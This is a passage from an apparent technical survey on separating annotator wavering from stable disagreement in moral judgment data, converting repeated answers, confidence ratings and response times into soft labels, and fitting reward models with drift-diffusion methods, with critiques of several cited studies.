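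The same calculation for all three contested pairs in Study Two gives similar results.

| Split between A and B | Mean stability | Total variance | Wavering | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53/47 | 86.4% | 0.249 | 0.097 | 0.152 |
| 63/37 | 85.8% | 0.233 | 0.102 | 0.131 |
| 72/28 | 87.9% | 0.202 | 0.085 | 0.117 |

People did not waver most on the pair that split them most evenly, though the differences are small for a sample of 52. A developer who judged how torn people were by the split alone would have ranked these pairs differently from one who looked at wavering.

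The chance that one person's two answers differ is twice the wavering part, or about 19% for the 53/47 pair. This is the figure to compare with the 14% of people who changed sides on the sacrificial dilemmas.

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, separate wavering from disagreement in order to test models. Their method estimates how consistent annotators are with themselves, uses this to remove noise from the labels, and compares a model's predictions with the stable opinion of each annotator. In a simplified version, suppose that a share q of people stably favour A, and that everyone departs from their stable opinion at the same rate f. The share of answers for A is then P = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)f, which gives

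q = (P − f) / (1 − 2f)

If 80% of answers go to A and f is 0.136, then q is 0.91, so only about 9% of people stably favour B, although 20% of the answers went to B. For the 53/47 pair, q is 0.54, so almost all of the disagreement remains after removing the noise.

When Gordon and colleagues applied their method to toxic comment detection, the model's ROC AUC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.95 to 0.73. A model that gives one answer per comment cannot agree with everyone when people stably disagree, and the usual tests don't show this. The method treats wavering as noise and removes it. A developer interested in moral uncertainty can also separate wavering from stable disagreement, but should keep both.

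Ambiguity is much harder to separate from annotator error when annotators are not asked the same question again. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of methods for modelling disagreement, notes that common agreement measures such as Cohen's kappa do not distinguish ambiguous items from unreliable annotators. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a method that uses information about annotators' social groups to filter out errors while keeping genuine disagreement. The method works on existing data sets, but it identifies disagreement between groups, which is not evidence about whether any one annotator is torn.

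### Answers from people without a settled view

A person who wavers may also have no view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this is a serious problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training a model with a reward model's scores. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which people answered the same political questions at different times. For several questions, people's earlier and later answers were only weakly related, and many answers seemed to be non-attitudes, given by people who had no real opinion.

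Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form as they answer, using whatever considerations come to mind. An annotator might think of the patient's children on Monday and of the waiting list on Thursday. Constructed preferences still carry some information about a person's values, while non-attitudes carry none. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A, and that a developer can reasonably train on it.

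To look for both, they used PRISM, a data set in which people scored chatbot replies. They found 44 cases where the same person scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as mistakes such as not reading the reply, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

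These cases provide little evidence of how common non-attitudes are on moral questions. Ghafouri and colleagues chose cases where the scores differed, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how often scores differ. Eighteen concerned greetings and similar exchanges, and only four concerned contested values. The researchers classified none of those four as a non-attitude, largely because they looked for non-attitudes where they could think of no plausible preference about the content. By that standard, an annotator who has never thought about kidney allocation would not have a non-attitude about it, because other people plausibly have preferences. Converse's idea, however, concerns whether the person has a view, whatever the topic.

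The kidney studies provide a better test. High stability on the easy pairs doesn't rule out non-attitudes, because most of the features favoured the same patient and people could answer without any view on how to weigh dependents against waiting time. Keswani and colleagues found stronger evidence against non-attitudes when they partly predicted where people would waver, using those people's answers to other pairs. Such predictions would fail if people had no priorities. People may still have constructed those priorities during the first session and then kept to them.

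Ghafouri and colleagues also examined ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Two of the prompts asked, in different words, how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated them 100 and 0. Across three pairs of prompts that the authors considered equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points about 17% of the time. The average ratings of the reactor prompts were 80 and 65, so the wording affected the group as well as individuals.

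The paper claims that inconsistent raters are more lenient. On average, the less consistent half rated prompts 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. The paper reports that removing the inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts.

The effect of filtering is probably smaller than 18.6%. In the paper's detailed results, which simulate panels of five raters, using only the consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11%), and using only the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% appears to come from adding these two numbers, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. Removing half of the raters at random would also change some close verdicts, so filtering should be compared with that.

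The measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem, because it does not use repeated questions. Ghafouri and colleagues took each person's ratings of prompts on one theme, such as child harm, and compared their variance with that of random selections of the same person's ratings. But Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts with many levels of harm. Someone who carefully distinguishes mild prompts from severe ones on the same theme will have widely spread ratings and look inconsistent, while someone who rates anything to do with the theme as very harmful will look consistent and also be strict. The result therefore does not show that people who waver are more lenient, and removing the "inconsistent" raters could remove the people who make the finest distinctions.

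Ghafouri and colleagues respond to several objections, including that a better statistical model of noise could handle all these inconsistencies. They reply that different causes need different remedies. A developer should discard an answer from someone with no view, but should rewrite a question whose wording changes the answers. This seems right, though they also rely on the link with leniency, which is weaker support.

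Random inconsistencies would average out over many annotators, but the 15-point gap between the reactor prompts is an average over about 90 people. Inattention could also explain inconsistencies, but the paper argues that they remain among people who pass attention checks and depend on the content and wording. The kidney studies likewise found wavering after excluding sessions with failed attention checks. In response to the objection that repeats cost too much, the paper argues that repeating a small subset is enough to be useful. It concedes that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in practice, or whether filtering by consistency produces better reward models.

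### A protocol for repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest finding unreliable annotators by repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, adding 500 repeats to 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each raises the cost from $5,000 to $5,250. Some of the repeats should be easy cases, because someone who changes their answers to those is probably not paying attention.

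A developer can measure wavering on a particular case by having many people answer it twice. Half the share of people who switch is an estimate of the variance due to wavering. If 40 of 200 people switch, the estimate is 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.014. Estimating one person's chance of choosing A takes many more answers from that person. Someone with a 70% chance gives the same answer twice 58% of the time, and someone who is evenly torn does so 50% of the time, so two answers barely distinguish them. Even after ten answers, the standard error for the person with a 70% chance is about 14 percentage points. A developer could ask a small panel to answer the most contested cases ten times or more and have everyone else answer them twice.

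If the gap between repeats is too short, people remember their answers and seem more consistent than they are. If it is too long, they have time to change their minds. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 20 other items between repeats, preferably in a different session, and a gap of one to two weeks for research. A reasonable schedule is to ask twice in the first session, then again one and two weeks later. If people switch answers more often between weeks than within the first session, the difference is a rough estimate of how much their views drifted, though memory may account for some of it.

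To disguise repeated questions, the developer can swap the patients' positions, shuffle the features and place the repeats among new cases. For dilemmas in story form, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong replaced the characters' names with others of the same gender, ethnicity and length. The rest of the wording should stay the same, because changing it can change the answer, as it did with the reactor prompts. The developer should also record the layout and check whether people favour the patient on the left, because if they do, swapping positions would cause some of the changed answers.

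**How to tell reflection from noise.** A change of mind based on reasons should usually last, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 241 of their participants a third time. People who had switched sides between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of switching in the third as people who had not. Only 16% reported changing their minds about any dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and they accounted for only 19% of the switches between the first two rounds. This suggests that most switches did not come from reflection. However, people close to the middle will switch often, so the higher odds do not show how many of the first switches lasted.

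A sharper test is to take only the people who switched between their first two answers and check which of the two their third answer matches. Suppose a person's chance p of choosing A stays fixed and each answer is independent. The chance of A, then B, then B is p(1 − p)², and the chance of B, then A, then A is p²(1 − p). These add up to p(1 − p), which is half of 2p(1 − p), the chance of switching. So the third answer should match the second answer half the time, whatever p is. If it matches for 70 of 100 people who switched, about 40 of the 100 probably made a lasting change, since half of the other 60 would match by chance.

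A lasting change can still come from fatigue, so the developer should also ask the annotator about it. The developer should wait until after the final repeat to show her the conflicting answers and ask which one she stands by and why. She may have misread the case, found a reason to change her mind, decided that the two claims are equal, or still be unable to tell which is stronger. The developer should check her explanation against her answers, because some people in the study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong reported changing their minds although their ratings had not changed. If she gives a reason and her later answers agree with it, the developer can use the later answers. If she still cannot tell, the developer should keep the full count of her answers for and against each patient, so that her label can reflect the doubt.

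## Building soft labels and training on them

A developer who has collected repeated answers, confidence ratings and response times still has to turn them into numbers a model can learn from. The conversion matters because the usual training loss heavily penalises confident predictions that conflict with the label.

### How a soft label changes training

The soft-label loss for reward models is an example of cross-entropy, which works for any model that predicts probabilities:

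loss = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Here p is the label (1 for a hard label), and q is the probability the model assigns to kidney patient A. The table compares four predictions.

| Model's probability for A | Loss if the label is 1 | Loss if the label is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.19 |

A prediction of 0.98 has a low loss against the hard label. Against a label of 0.7, its loss is 1.19, almost twice that of a prediction of 0.7 and much higher than that of a prediction of 0.5. Nearly all of this loss comes from patient B, who gets 30% of the label's probability but only 2% of the model's (0.3 × 3.91 = 1.17).

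Even a perfect prediction has a cross-entropy of 0.61 when the label is 0.7. The excess over this minimum is the KL divergence, which is 0.58 for the prediction of 0.98. Some developers train on the KL divergence instead, which leads to the same predictions because the minimum depends only on the label. Cross-entropy scores from different data sets are not comparable, since even a perfect model scores worse where people are more divided.

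*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) gives an argument for soft labels. If 70% of future answers to a case will be A, the model's average loss on those answers is the cross-entropy between its prediction and a soft label of 0.7 for A. A hard label is therefore the ideal target only if everyone would give the same answer.

### From raw answers to one label

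Suppose an annotator, Irene, has judged the same pair ten times over two weeks and chosen A eight times. Ten answers are too few to pin down her chance of choosing A, so the developer starts with a uniform prior, which treats every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This amounts to adding one imaginary answer for each patient:

(8 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 0.75

Two answers for A out of two would also give 0.75, although they are much weaker evidence. The developer should therefore store the counts with the label.

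A uniform prior is too cautious when people usually give the same answer again. On the kidney pair that split people 53 to 47, a person's two answers matched about 81% of the time, so a single A there should get a label of about 0.8, but the uniform prior gives 0.67. A prior fitted to that rate would add only about 0.3 imaginary answers for each patient. Irene's label would change only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.78.

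Irene also says she is 90% sure of A. On other cases where she said 90%, she later chose the same patient 84% of the time, so her calibrated confidence is 0.84. The developer can treat this rating as worth a certain number of extra answers. If it is worth four, the label becomes

(8 + 1 + 4 × 0.84) / (10 + 2 + 4) = 0.77

If Irene had answered only once, the rating would make up more than half of the label instead of a quarter.

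Her answers and her confidence largely come from the same state of mind, so combining the two numbers as if they were independent evidence would wrongly count it twice. Her answers give odds of 3 to 1 for A, and her confidence gives 5.25 to 1. Multiplying them gives 15.75 to 1, or a label of 0.94, which is higher than the label from either number alone.

Her response time comes last. It doesn't show which patient she favours, so it should affect only how far the label moves towards 0.5. Let s be her slowness, from 0 for her fastest answers to 1 for her slowest on cases of similar length. Then

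label = 0.5 + (1 − k·s) × (0.77 − 0.5)

where k sets the strength of the pull. If s is 0.8 and k is 0.2, the label is 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.27 = 0.73.

To choose k, the developer uses cases that the same people judged in two sessions. The developer builds labels from the first session with several values of k and keeps the value whose labels have the lowest cross-entropy with the held-out answers from the second. If k = 0 does best, the response times add nothing and the developer should leave them out. The weight of the confidence rating has to be fitted together with k, because a hesitant annotator may already have reported low confidence.

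A k of about 0.2 is realistic, judging by Keswani and colleagues' kidney study, in which people's slowest answers were about 8 percentage points less stable than their fastest. If stability fell from 88% to 80%, for example, its distance from 50% would shrink from 38 points to 30, or by about a fifth.

The final 0.73 estimates Irene's chance of choosing A, since the developer fitted every part of it to later choices. It may differ from her credence that A is right. A developer who wants her credence should rely on her stated confidence, but can't use later choices to check whether that number is accurate.

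### When a guessed conversion does harm

Labels set by a rule, without fitting, can be miscalibrated. Suppose a rule gives the chosen patient 0.95 after a fast answer and 0.55 after a slow one, but people repeat 84% of their fast answers and 74% of their slow ones. The table shows the cross-entropy between three sets of labels and people's later answers, assuming half of the first answers were fast.

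| Labels for fast and slow answers | Fast | Slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed: 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.522 | 0.650 | 0.586 |
| Response time ignored: 0.79 for both | 0.448 | 0.580 | 0.514 |
| Fitted: 0.84 and 0.74 | 0.440 | 0.573 | 0.506 |

The guess correctly gives slow answers softer labels, but it does much worse than ignoring response time. Fitting improves the average by 0.008, while guessing worsens it by 0.072. When effects are as small as those in the kidney studies, a developer gains little from using response times and can lose more by overreacting to them.

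Fixed conversions are common. When Wu and colleagues built soft labels without confidence ratings, they gave every first choice a weight of 0.7 and every second choice 0.3. These fixed weights may be why second choices did not help the classifier until the researchers added the confidence ratings.

### One label per person or one per case

Suppose everyone who judges a pair is 51% sure that A should have the kidney. If each person votes, A gets every vote and the vote share is 1.0, but if each person gives a probability, the average is 0.51. Collins and colleagues use a similar example about photographs to argue that even a large number of votes can misrepresent people's uncertainty.

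Once each person has a soft label, the developer can average the labels or train on each one separately. Suppose Irene's label is 0.9 and another annotator's is 0.5. If the model's only input is the case, its average loss on the two labels equals its loss on their mean, 0.7. Both methods therefore have the same ideal prediction.

In practice, training on separate labels and training on averaged labels can give different results, because training takes small steps on random samples of the data. When Collins and colleagues trained image classifiers on one person's label at a time, the average cross-entropy was 1.28, compared with 1.37 for averaged labels, though the margins of error overlapped. They cite Peterson and colleagues' suggestion that separate labels give a more varied training signal. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes an extensive comparison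 from 2025 in which two simple methods, training on vote shares and training on each person's answer, outperformed more complex ones.

Keeping the labels separate matters more if the model also learns who gave each one, because the model can then predict that Irene will favour A and that someone else will be torn. Separate labels also let the developer work out how much of the variation comes from individual annotators wavering and how much from disagreement between them, which is impossible from an average of 0.7. Averaging is adequate when the model only needs to predict the overall split, as long as the developer keeps the original data.

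### Why label smoothing is not enough

Label smoothing is a standard technique that softens every hard label by the same amount. With two options and a smoothing rate of 0.1, the chosen option gets 0.95 and the other 0.05. A pair of patients that Irene found agonising gets the same label as a pair where every feature favoured A. Smoothing can make a model less confident in general, but it gives the model no information about which cases are difficult.

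Sugiyama and Uchida (2025), in *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes*, analyse soft labels that mix a hard label with extra information:

soft label = λ × hard label + (1 − λ) × extra information

They prove that the error in such a label has two separate parts. One is the error in the probability of the chosen option, which the developer can remove by setting λ correctly. The other is the error in how the label divides the remaining probability among the other options, which depends only on the extra information. They conclude that extra information is useful mainly for dividing that remainder, and in their experiments second choices helped even when λ was the same for every case.

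That conclusion doesn't apply to a choice between two patients, because any probability A does not get must go to B. The only way to improve the label is to estimate the chance of the chosen option more accurately for each case, which is what the repeats, confidence and response times are for. If the annotator could also choose a lottery, her second choice would matter too.

Experiments support varying soft labels from case to case, but much of the gain can come from softening alone. Collins and colleagues replaced the labels of 900 mostly ambiguous photographs. With hard labels, the model's cross-entropy with other people's answers was 2.03. It fell to 1.60 with labels that gave all ten categories equal probability, and to 1.37 with their own soft labels. The equal-probability labels, which contained no information about the photograph, therefore produced about two-thirds of the improvement.

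Wu and colleagues found something similar on their disinformation data. Smoothing cut the classifier's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from 0.19 to 0.10. Soft labels based on annotators' confidence did no better on that measure, but they raised the F1 score from 69.0 to 71.1, while smoothing barely changed it. On the vaccine tweets, smoothing lowered F1 from 73.1 to 68.8. In *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), soft labels also brought models closer to annotators' answers than smoothing did, with a KL divergence of 0.36 compared with 0.47.

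A developer who tests labels based on response time should compare them with a second set in which every label is softened equally, by the average amount used in the first set. Otherwise, an improvement could come entirely from lower confidence.

### Experiments with images and text

In the best-known early experiment, Peterson and colleagues collected 511,400 judgments of 10,000 small photographs, about 51 for each. They trained eight kinds of image classifier on the resulting vote shares and on ordinary hard labels. On new photographs of the usual kind, training on vote shares raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% and lowered cross-entropy from 0.7 to 0.5. On photographs of less typical members of each category, such as a zebra for "horse", accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4% and cross-entropy fell from 2.9 to 1.8. The classifiers trained on vote shares were much less confident when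 they were wrong but only slightly less confident when they were right.

They also tested whether it helped to give each photograph its own soft label. After extra training on hard labels, one classifier had a cross-entropy of 0.54 with people's answers. This fell to 0.42 when every photograph in a category had the same soft label, and to 0.34 when each photograph had its own vote shares. Training on individual votes drawn at random from those shares worked about as well, with a cross-entropy of 0.35.

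The detailed labels that Collins and colleagues collected for some of the same photographs also help show how precise a confidence rating needs to be. Using the percentages people stated gave a cross-entropy of 1.28 to 1.29, only slightly better than the 1.30 from splitting the probability equally between each person's first and second choices. The percentages took longer to collect.

Soft labels seem to help most on ambiguous cases. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) compared clear and ambiguous images of handwritten digits. On ambiguous digits, soft labels added 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points of accuracy beyond the benefit of correcting wrong majority labels. The gain on clear digits was smaller. Moral cases that divide annotators may be more like the ambiguous digits, though an ambiguous digit usually has a correct answer that its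 writer could confirm.

*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) comes closer to moral data. Annotators looked for enthymemes, arguments with an unstated part, and disagreed most about the implicit ones. Majority voting tended to relabel these as containing no enthymeme. With soft labels, a model found 71% of the implicit cases instead of 61%. The training method changed along with the labels, so the gain may not come entirely from the disagreement.

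### Moral data with vote distributions

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) is a large, two-part collection of moral judgments that keeps the full distribution of votes. The Anecdotes are 32,766 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, with 626,714 votes from other users. A vote can blame the story's author, the other person, everybody or nobody, or ask for more information. The last option is useful because it lets voters report missing facts instead of giving a moral verdict, but it received only about 2% of votes. The Dilemmas are 10,000 pairs of actions, such as asking a family to keep their toddler quiet in a library versus putting parsley on a roommate's eggs. For each pair, at least five people judged which action was less ethical.

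The researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model, on the same data in four ways. The table shows each version's cross-entropy with people's votes on cases outside the training set.

| Training labels | Dilemmas | Anecdotes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.578 | 1.043 |
| Each vote as a separate example | 0.570 | 1.045 |
| Vote shares | 0.570 | 1.027 |
| Vote counts with a Dirichlet-multinomial layer | 0.570 | 1.027 |
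| *Equal probability for every answer* | 0.693 | 1.609 |
| *Estimated best possible score* | 0.495 | 0.735 |

Lourie and colleagues estimate the best possible score in a way that allows for disagreement among people. They use the pattern of votes across all cases to infer which true vote shares are plausible for each case, then calculate the expected loss of a model that predicted those shares exactly.

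Soft labels closed only about a tenth of the gap between majority-vote training and the best possible score on the Dilemmas, and a twentieth on the Anecdotes. The gains look small partly because the researchers adjusted every model's overall confidence before scoring it, which removes much of the overconfidence that hard labels cause. The gap on the Anecdotes probably remains large because complicated stories are hard to understand.

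Training on each vote separately did not help on the Anecdotes because some stories had thousands more votes than others and dominated the training. A developer who keeps people's labels separate should give each case the same total weight, unless there is a reason to emphasise the cases with more votes.

The Dirichlet-multinomial layer distinguishes two predictions that an ordinary model would express as the same 0.5. One is that people will divide evenly, and the other is that they will agree, without indicating on which answer. The layer gives each answer a positive number that works like a count of imaginary votes. Counts of 50 and 50 are a confident prediction of an even split, while counts of 0.5 and 0.5 predict a lopsided vote in one direction or the other. Each answer's average predicted share is 0.5 in both cases, and neither pair of counts shows whether individual voters were torn.

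In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*, Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) trained three small chatbot models on the response distributions from Scruples. On the Dilemmas, cross-entropy fell from 0.732 to 0.699 for Zephyr, from 0.709 to 0.700 for Mistral and from 0.743 to 0.684 for Llama. They call the improvements significant, but always answering 50/50 would score 0.693, so after training Zephyr and Mistral still did worse than that and Llama did only slightly better. The older RoBERTa model scored far better.

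The paper's claim that the trained Mistral model matched GPT-4o, which scored 0.669, appears to rest on a misprint. Mistral's score is 0.670 in the text but 0.700 in the results table, and only the table's figure fits the reported improvement of 1.26%. The results on the Anecdotes were better. Llama's score improved from 0.853 to 0.601, although Senthilkumar and colleagues had simplified the five verdicts to right or wrong.

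In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) used a Bayesian model to analyse more than 250,000 annotations of whether texts express moral values such as care, fairness or loyalty. The model estimates how reliable each annotator is and, from that, the probability that each label is true. They used these probabilities to evaluate language models, not to train them. The language models missed moral content in 19% of the cases where it was present, compared with 53% for the average annotator, but raised slightly more false alarms.

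This method assumes that each text has one true label, so its probabilities express doubt about which label that is. Suppose each annotator is right 80% of the time, and answers A and B are equally likely at the start. Each vote for A then multiplies the odds of A by 4, and each vote for B divides them by 4. A vote of 6 to 4 gives A a probability of 0.94, and a vote of 60 to 40 gives it a probability of almost exactly 1, although 60% of annotators chose A both times. That may be reasonable for deciding whether a text mentions fairness, but for deciding who should get a kidney, it would treat a stable minority of 40% as mistaken.

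### What won the recent competitions

Several competitions now score models on how well they predict disagreement between people. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which 15 teams worked with data on sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. Teams could predict the distribution of answers to each item, each annotator's answer, or both.

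Opt-ICL, a system by Sorensen and Choi, came first overall on both tasks. They trained a language model on more than 40 data sets in which annotators disagreed, then on each competition data set. To predict an annotator's answer, they put as many of that person's earlier answers as possible into the prompt. They then combined the individual predictions into a soft label. The second- and third-placed systems, DeMeVa and twinhter, also started by predicting individual annotators' answers.

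Annotators' earlier answers improved Opt-ICL's predictions a great deal, while age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. This is a good reason to store each annotator's labels separately. But every annotator in the test was also in the training data, so the results do not show how well the method works for new people. On the irony data, only Opt-ICL predicted individuals significantly better than a baseline that always gave the most common answer. The organisers suggest that the large number of annotators, 506, may explain this, but four teams beat the same baseline on the sarcasm data, which had 872 annotators.

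The organisers replaced cross-entropy with measures of distance on which a perfect prediction always scores zero. For rating scales, they used a measure that penalises a prediction more the further it is from the true rating. It would suit moral ratings from 1 to 7, where mistaking a 6 for a 7 is a smaller error than mistaking it for a 1.

The EXIST competition is closer to ethics, since it concerns sexism in memes and short videos. In 2026, 122 teams took part and submitted 523 sets of soft predictions. In *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026*, Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues (2026) describe the soft-label system that came first at sorting sexist memes into types such as stereotyping and objectification. They used an existing Google model to turn each meme into a list of numbers, then trained a small network on the annotators' vote shares with the KL divergence. The same approach came fourth both at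 detecting sexism and at judging whether a meme promoted or condemned it.

When the organisers scored hard labels instead, the team's best places on the three tasks were 8th, 14th and 12th. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) reports the reverse in 2023, when the team that best predicted majority labels ranked only 14th to 16th at predicting the distribution. A developer who chooses a model by its accuracy on majority labels may therefore pick one that represents uncertainty poorly.

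### Response time and reported difficulty in moral training data

None of the moral data sets described above provides an example of a model trained on response times or reported difficulty. Scruples contains only votes, and the kidney researchers used response times to study people's answers, not to build labels. The nearest example for reported confidence is Wu and colleagues' work on attitudes to vaccines, in which annotators classified other people's opinions.

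The closest work on response time is *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (2026), in which Arcos, Rosso and Gomis-Vicent recorded reaction times, eye movements, heart rate and brain activity while 16 people viewed 3,984 memes. Participants spent an average of 13.7 seconds on memes that were not sexist, 15.8 on directly sexist ones and 17.6 on those that condemned sexism. The extra time may reflect the effort of understanding a meme's irony as much as any moral doubt.

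Adding the physiological data raised a model's AUC for detecting sexism by 3.4%, to 0.794, where guessing scores 0.5. But Arcos and colleagues used these signals as inputs, alongside the meme, and kept majority votes as hard labels. Before the model could judge a new meme in the same way, people would have to view it while wearing sensors. Hard labels also can't represent the ties among the six annotators on roughly 15% of memes, where signs of hesitation might have been most informative.

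The value of the brain recordings is also uncertain. Fasulo and colleagues tested the recordings supplied for the 2026 competition and found almost no difference between sexist and other memes, although their test could detect only linear patterns. They left the sensor data out of their system.

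## Training reward models with response times

A developer can also skip soft labels and fit a reward model directly to people's choices and response times. Five papers from 2024 to 2026 do this, but none uses moral judgments. They study preferences, such as which food, picture or chatbot reply someone likes better. Four rely on the drift-diffusion model, in which preference strength r equals the average choice divided by the average decision time if the threshold is 1. They differ mainly in how much they assume about the people answering.

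### Learning one person's preferences

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* makes the strongest assumptions. In a linear bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses two options to show a person and must identify the person's favourite before time runs out. "Linear" means an option's value is a weighted sum of its features.

The program shows each pair several times and divides the average choice by the average decision time, which gives the difference in value between the two options. It then fits feature weights to these differences by linear regression. After each round of questions, it drops the options with the lowest estimated values.

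Without response times, the program learns little from pairs with an obvious winner. It could concentrate on close pairs, but people take longer to answer those, and which pairs are close is unknown at the start. In the paper's simulations, a choice-only program that targeted close pairs made more errors than one that did not. A program that used response times did better than both.

For the simulations based on real data, the researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant and used it to generate new answers, so the simulated people behaved exactly as the method assumes. They also warn that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourcing, where people's attention varies.

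This method requires repeating each pair. With a threshold of 1 and a weak preference, dividing each choice by its own response time would give estimates about 83% too high on average.

### Keeping errors in the times out of the scores

Most annotation data contain one answer per pair. Sawarni and colleagues handle this by training one model to predict the average decision time for each pair, using what it learns from similar pairs, and another to predict preference strength. If Y is the choice (+1 or −1) and t is the predicted time, the obvious loss is

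(Y − r·t)²

This loss is lowest on average when r equals the average choice divided by t, so any error in t causes an error in r. Suppose the true preference strength is 1, so the average choice and the average time are both 0.76. If the model predicts a time of 0.91, which is 20% too long, the estimate of r is 0.76 / 0.91, or about 0.83, instead of 1. Errors like this are likely because individual times are noisy and the developer may misjudge how much of each was spent reading.

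Sawarni and colleagues therefore add a correction, which gives what they call an orthogonal loss:

(Y − (T − t)·r₀ − r·t)²

Here T is the time the person actually took, and r₀ is a rough first estimate of preference strength from choices alone. The loss is now lowest when

r = r₀ + (average choice − r₀ × average time) / t

If r₀ is 0.8 and the predicted time is again 0.91, the estimate is 0.8 + (0.76 − 0.8 × 0.76) / 0.91 = 0.97. The error falls from 17% to 3% because it is now the product of two errors, the 0.2 in r₀ and the 17% caused by the predicted time. If either r₀ or the predicted time is exactly right, the error is zero.

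Sawarni and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much the estimates vary when the reward function is linear and the developer has many answers. The table applies the theorem to the simplest case, in which every comparison has the same preference strength. The last two columns give the variance of the estimate multiplied by the number of answers.

| Preference r | Chance of choosing the preferred option | Choices only | Choices and times |
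|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 14 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 101 | 3.0 |

When a reward model is trained on choices alone, the variance of its estimates grows exponentially with preference strength, r. Adding response times slows this growth to roughly in proportion to r. At r = 3, a developer using only choices would need over 30 times as many answers to reach the same precision. At r = 0, response times bring no improvement.

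In their largest test, Sawarni and colleagues used Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 images that people had compared. They simulated both the choices and the response times with the drift-diffusion model, treating the scores of an existing model, PickScore, as the true preferences. The orthogonal loss recovered preference strengths more accurately than the simpler loss or training on choices alone, and the resulting model picked better images. This shows that the method works on images if people behave as the drift-diffusion model assumes, but a simulation can't test that assumption.

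### Annotators with different preferences

Sawarni and colleagues assume that everyone has the same preferences. Echenique and colleagues allow preferences to differ and try to estimate the average preference from anonymous people who may each answer only once.

The developer cannot estimate this average from choices alone. Suppose 70% of annotators slightly prefer patient B (r = −0.5) and 30% strongly prefer patient A (r = 2). With a threshold of 1, A gets 27% of the first group's answers and 98% of the second group's, or 48% overall. A Bradley–Terry model trained on these answers gives B a small lead (r = −0.03), but the average preference is 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 2 = 0.25, in favour of A. The split would be the same if everyone had an r of −0.03, so the developer could not tell the two populations apart however many choices they collected.

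The populations do differ in their response times, since most of the answers for A in the mixed population come quickly. Echenique and colleagues count each choice as +1 or −1 and multiply it by a weight that depends on its time. They prove that one particular set of weights makes the results average out to the true average preference, whatever the mix of people. For a threshold of 1, these weights are:

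| Decision time | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

Fast answers get the largest weights and have nearly all the influence, so the method is vulnerable to annotators who click without reading. Random clicks would cancel out on average but add a lot of noise. They would also lower the estimated threshold, which the method infers mainly from the fastest answers.

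Echenique and colleagues show that when people's thresholds differ, the estimated threshold tends towards the lowest one. If half the annotators have a threshold of 1 and the more cautious half have a threshold of 2, then with enough data the method would treat everyone's threshold as 1, and a cautious annotator's weak preference would count for only about a ninth of its real strength. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate threshold for each known group, such as people who used the same interface, but this does not help with differences within a group.

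A test of the method used real response times from 98 people, who chose between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. The target was the average of the preferences estimated separately for each person. The method's estimate had a similarity to this target of about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 using choices alone. The improvement is small, and the choices were simple and took little reading.

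Even if the method works, a developer has to decide whether average preference strength is the right target for moral questions. Echenique and colleagues defend it on utilitarian grounds, since it lets a few strong preferences outweigh many weak ones. The shared threshold provides the common unit for comparing strength between people. In a moral survey, though, the fastest answers may come from the people with the firmest convictions. The method would give their answers more weight, even though they are not necessarily right or the most affected by the decision.

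*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) describes a model that adapts to differences between people without retraining. It takes a few of a new person's answers as input and predicts that person's next choice. Sun, Xu and Wei tested it on 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. With 16 example answers, its accuracy for people outside the training data was 63.1% from choices alone and 70.5% with response times added. With only four, response times raised accuracy from 58.1% to 60.5%.

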